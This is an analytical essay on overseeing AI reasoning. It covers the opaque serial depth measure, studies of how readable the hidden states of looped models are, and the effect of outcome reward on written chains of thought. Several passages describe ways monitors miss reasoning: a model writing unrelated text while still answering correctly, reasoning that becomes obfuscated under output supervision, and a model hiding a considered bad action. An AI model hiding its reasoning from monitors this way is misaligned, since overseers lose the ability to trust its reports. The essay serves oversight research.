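If depth is what matters, overseers need a way to measure it. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind proposed *opaque serial depth*, the length of the longest chain of operations that doesn't pass through something a person can interpret. Redwood Research made the measure more specific by defining what counts as interpretable.

In Redwood's version, a written token breaks the chain if three conditions hold. The model must have learned to produce such tokens by imitating material that people understand, such as text or code. Its outputs must be limited to tokens whose meanings came from that training, which rules out Coconut's latent thoughts. The developer must not have modified the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data, such as an encoding of its hidden states.

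For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, a hidden state of $d$ entries and a context of $n$ tokens, the depth is roughly

$$L \times \left(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 17\right)$$

where $\lceil\cdot\rceil$ means rounding up. The logarithms appear because each basic operation combines only two numbers, so adding up 8,192 numbers takes 13 rounds. With $d = 8{,}192$ and $n = 131{,}072$, each layer contributes $4 \times 13 + 17 + 17 = 86$ operations. A 100-layer model then has a depth of 8,600.

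Looping increases this figure, but writing a longer chain of thought does not, because every written token starts a new chain. If the 100 layers run twice before each token, the depth doubles to 17,200. But 60 layers run twice have the same depth as 120 ordinary layers, as defenders of looping would expect. Latent thoughts can add far more depth, because the chain runs through all of them. According to Redwood, no open-source model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000, and doubling the depth by looping equals years of ordinary growth.

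A company can calculate the depth before training begins, so the measure can help it decide what to build, but it is only a proxy. Redwood considers DeepSeek-V4-Pro's high figure a flaw in the definition, because it comes from long chains of operations that do very little computation. The measure also ignores most of later training. For example, a model whose written reasoning has become illegible through reinforcement learning still counts as writing interpretable tokens.

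By design, the measure also gives no credit for a hidden state that happens to be readable. Even if a monitor decodes a state between loops, the whole vector continues into the next loop, including everything the decoder missed. When a model writes a token, by contrast, computation at the next position starts from that token and whatever attention retrieves.

### What can be read between loops

Some commentators argue that looped models may be easier to oversee than ordinary models of the same depth. If the number of loops varies during training, the model may have to answer after any of them, so it should be possible to decode every intermediate state into a token.

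A short calculation supports the premise. Suppose training stops after loop $t$ with probability $\pi_t$ and applies the loss $L_t$ only there. The average loss is then

$$\mathbb{E}[L] = \sum_t \pi_t L_t$$

which has the same form as a weighted per-loop loss. Varying the loop count therefore puts pressure on every state at which training sometimes stops. It also has the same blind spots as per-loop loss.

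In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) measured how decodable the intermediate states are. They applied the output matrix directly to these states and checked how often the most probable token was the one the model went on to produce.

| Model | Where in the computation | Most probable token matches the output |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro-2.6B | End of a loop | 64–71% |
| Ouro-2.6B | Middle of a loop | 1–7% |
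| Huginn | Most of its loops | 15–25% |
| Huginn | After the closing layers | 63% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, no loops | Layers 8 to 40 | At most 9% |

Ouro's states are readable at the points where training applied the readout and almost nowhere else. Huginn, which was trained with varying loop counts, is somewhat readable throughout. Wang and Reid suggest that the varying counts explain the difference. This is plausible, but Huginn differs from Ouro in several other ways, and Wang and Reid did not train a version of Huginn with a fixed count.

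Huginn's low figures partly reflect the choice of decoder. During training, the looped state always passed through two closing layers before reaching the output matrix. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) decoded states with and without these closing layers on simple arithmetic. The state after the loop's fourth and last layer gave almost nothing but numbers among its top five tokens when decoded through the closing layers, but gave words such as "friendships" and "impulse" when decoded directly. For the states after the loop's first two layers, decoding through the closing layers gave virtually no numbers, while direct decoding gave many.

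The claim about readouts would predict this result. Training made the states readable by the decoder that the loss used, at the place where the loss used it. But direct decoding of the earlier layers worked without such training, so states can also become readable in other ways. The two studies disagree about where direct decoding works best. Wang and Reid found that it was most successful at the fourth layer, but they used chat prompts instead of arithmetic, which may explain the difference.

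Decoding a token is also of limited use to an overseer, because the token is the model's current guess at what to write next and may not contain the reason for that guess. Wang and Reid gave Ouro a riddle about the currency of a country shaped like a boot. Using a Jacobian lens fitted separately to each loop, they found only words such as "boots" and "shoe" in the middle of the first loop, but found "Italy" in the middle of the second. The step that explained the answer was thus most visible in the middle of a loop, where Ouro had no direct loss. On ordinary text, the third loop's prediction already matched the final one for 92% of tokens. A monitor could concentrate on the remaining 8%, but it would still detect only that the prediction had changed.

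Looping makes one kind of inspection easier. When Wang and Reid compared lenses fitted independently at different loops of Huginn, those at the same distance from their targets were almost identical, so a lens fitted to one loop can be used on the others. But each lens works over only about two loops. In Ouro, a lens fails to carry a concept from one loop into the next, even though the concept is present in both.

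The narrowing gap between what a model represents and what it outputs is weaker evidence for legibility than it first appears. In *Loop as a Bridge*, Chen, Liu and Shao (2026) ran Ouro with one to eight loops and prompted it to judge whether answers were safe and whether mathematical solutions were correct. They also trained linear probes to make the same judgements from its hidden states. With more loops, Ouro's output judgements generally improved while the probes slowly got worse, so the gap narrowed partly because of the probes' decline.

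A drop in a linear probe's performance doesn't mean the information is gone, since later states may hold it in a form the probe can't use. Either way, a monitor built from such probes detects less of it. Some of these tests also ran Ouro beyond the four loops it was trained with, where its states are less reliable.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues added a vector for a concept to Ouro's hidden state and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. The model could usually identify the concept only if they added the vector in the last loop. Wang and Reid suggest this is because each loop tends to rebuild its content from what came before, so a change has to continue through all the remaining loops to have a lasting effect.

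So far, neither model has been shown to carry out a long chain of hidden reasoning. Lu and colleagues tested whether Huginn's intermediate result became readable before its final one on 67 arithmetic problems it got right, and found that both became readable at about the same time. On GSM8K without written reasoning, Huginn's accuracy rose from 3.1% with four loops to 4.9% with 32, and stayed there up to 256. With written reasoning, its accuracy was 24.9% under strict marking.

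Huginn receives the question again at every loop, and Wang and Reid also tested what happens when a similar question replaces it partway through. In all 30 tests, the output changed to the new question's answer, even when the swap came at the twelfth of 16 loops. On these short questions, Huginn was recomputing its answer from the input rather than building on many loops of earlier work. These results are reassuring about Huginn, but it is a small and fairly weak model, and its failure to use many loops is weak evidence of what a much more capable model could learn to do with them.

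### Written reasoning under outcome reward

Written reasoning can itself be a variable that the training signal doesn't read. In reinforcement learning on outcomes, a grader scores only the final answer. Let $p(c)$ be the probability that the model writes the reasoning $c$, and $q(c)$ the chance that its answer then earns the reward. The average reward is

$$J = \sum_c p(c)\,q(c)$$

The content of $c$ affects the reward only through $q$, so if two pieces of reasoning lead to the right answer equally often, the reward does not favour the clearer one.

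Suppose a model either writes an intermediate step, with probability $p$, or skips it. If $p$ is a sigmoid function of a single adjustable number $\theta$, the derivative of the average reward is

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = p(1-p)\,(q_{\text{write}} - q_{\text{skip}})$$

A weak model might answer correctly 90% of the time after writing the step and 50% of the time without it. At $p = 0.5$ the derivative is 0.1, so training strongly encourages writing the step. If a more capable model succeeds 89% of the time without the step, the derivative falls to 0.0025. A length penalty of 0.02 on the step would then make the derivative negative, so training would discourage the model from writing it.

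The example fits OpenAI's observation that Astra seems to have less need to verbalise its reasoning, though it does not establish why Astra writes less. The example also shows why outcome reward can keep written reasoning informative for as long as a model depends on it. The grader does not score the text, but the model attends to it when producing the answer, so training controls whatever in the text affects the answer. Written reasoning has an advantage over latent thoughts because the model learned the meanings of its words from human text, and training puts little pressure on those meanings to change while they work.

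Grading the chain of thought directly would control its text but not the computation that produces the answer, just as giving a latent thought a target doesn't make the model use that thought. Astra shows how much the text and the computation can differ. OpenAI tested whether models could follow instructions about their own chains of thought, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 only 1.7%. In one published example, Astra wrote about an unrelated scene in its chain of thought, as instructed, and still answered a factual question correctly.

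That question needed recall more than reasoning. OpenAI has found no evidence that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text, so the text should remain informative on problems that Astra can't solve without writing. But Astra can now solve a wider range of problems without writing, and for those, innocent-looking text is weak evidence about what Astra computed.

OpenAI says it keeps automated graders from seeing the chain of thought, so that training does not reward reasoning for looking good. But a grader can affect reasoning that it never sees. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2025), which Redwood cites, argues that training a model to produce acceptable outputs can also make its unsupervised reasoning less revealing.

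Such spillover is unsurprising given how reinforcement learning works. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so a habit learned in one can carry over to the other, much as a student model in the subliminal-learning experiments gained a skill on outputs its loss never covered. The update also covers every token in an attempt, including the reasoning. If reasoning that openly describes a bad action tends to precede outputs that the grader rejects, training will make that reasoning rarer. This is good if the model stops considering the action, but the reward would be the same if the model still considered it and only stopped mentioning it.

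Hiding the reasoning from graders removes the direct pressure but leaves these indirect pressures in place. OpenAI's assurance about Astra also covers only direct pressure. The company is "fairly confident" that there was no significant direct pressure from grading the chain of thought.
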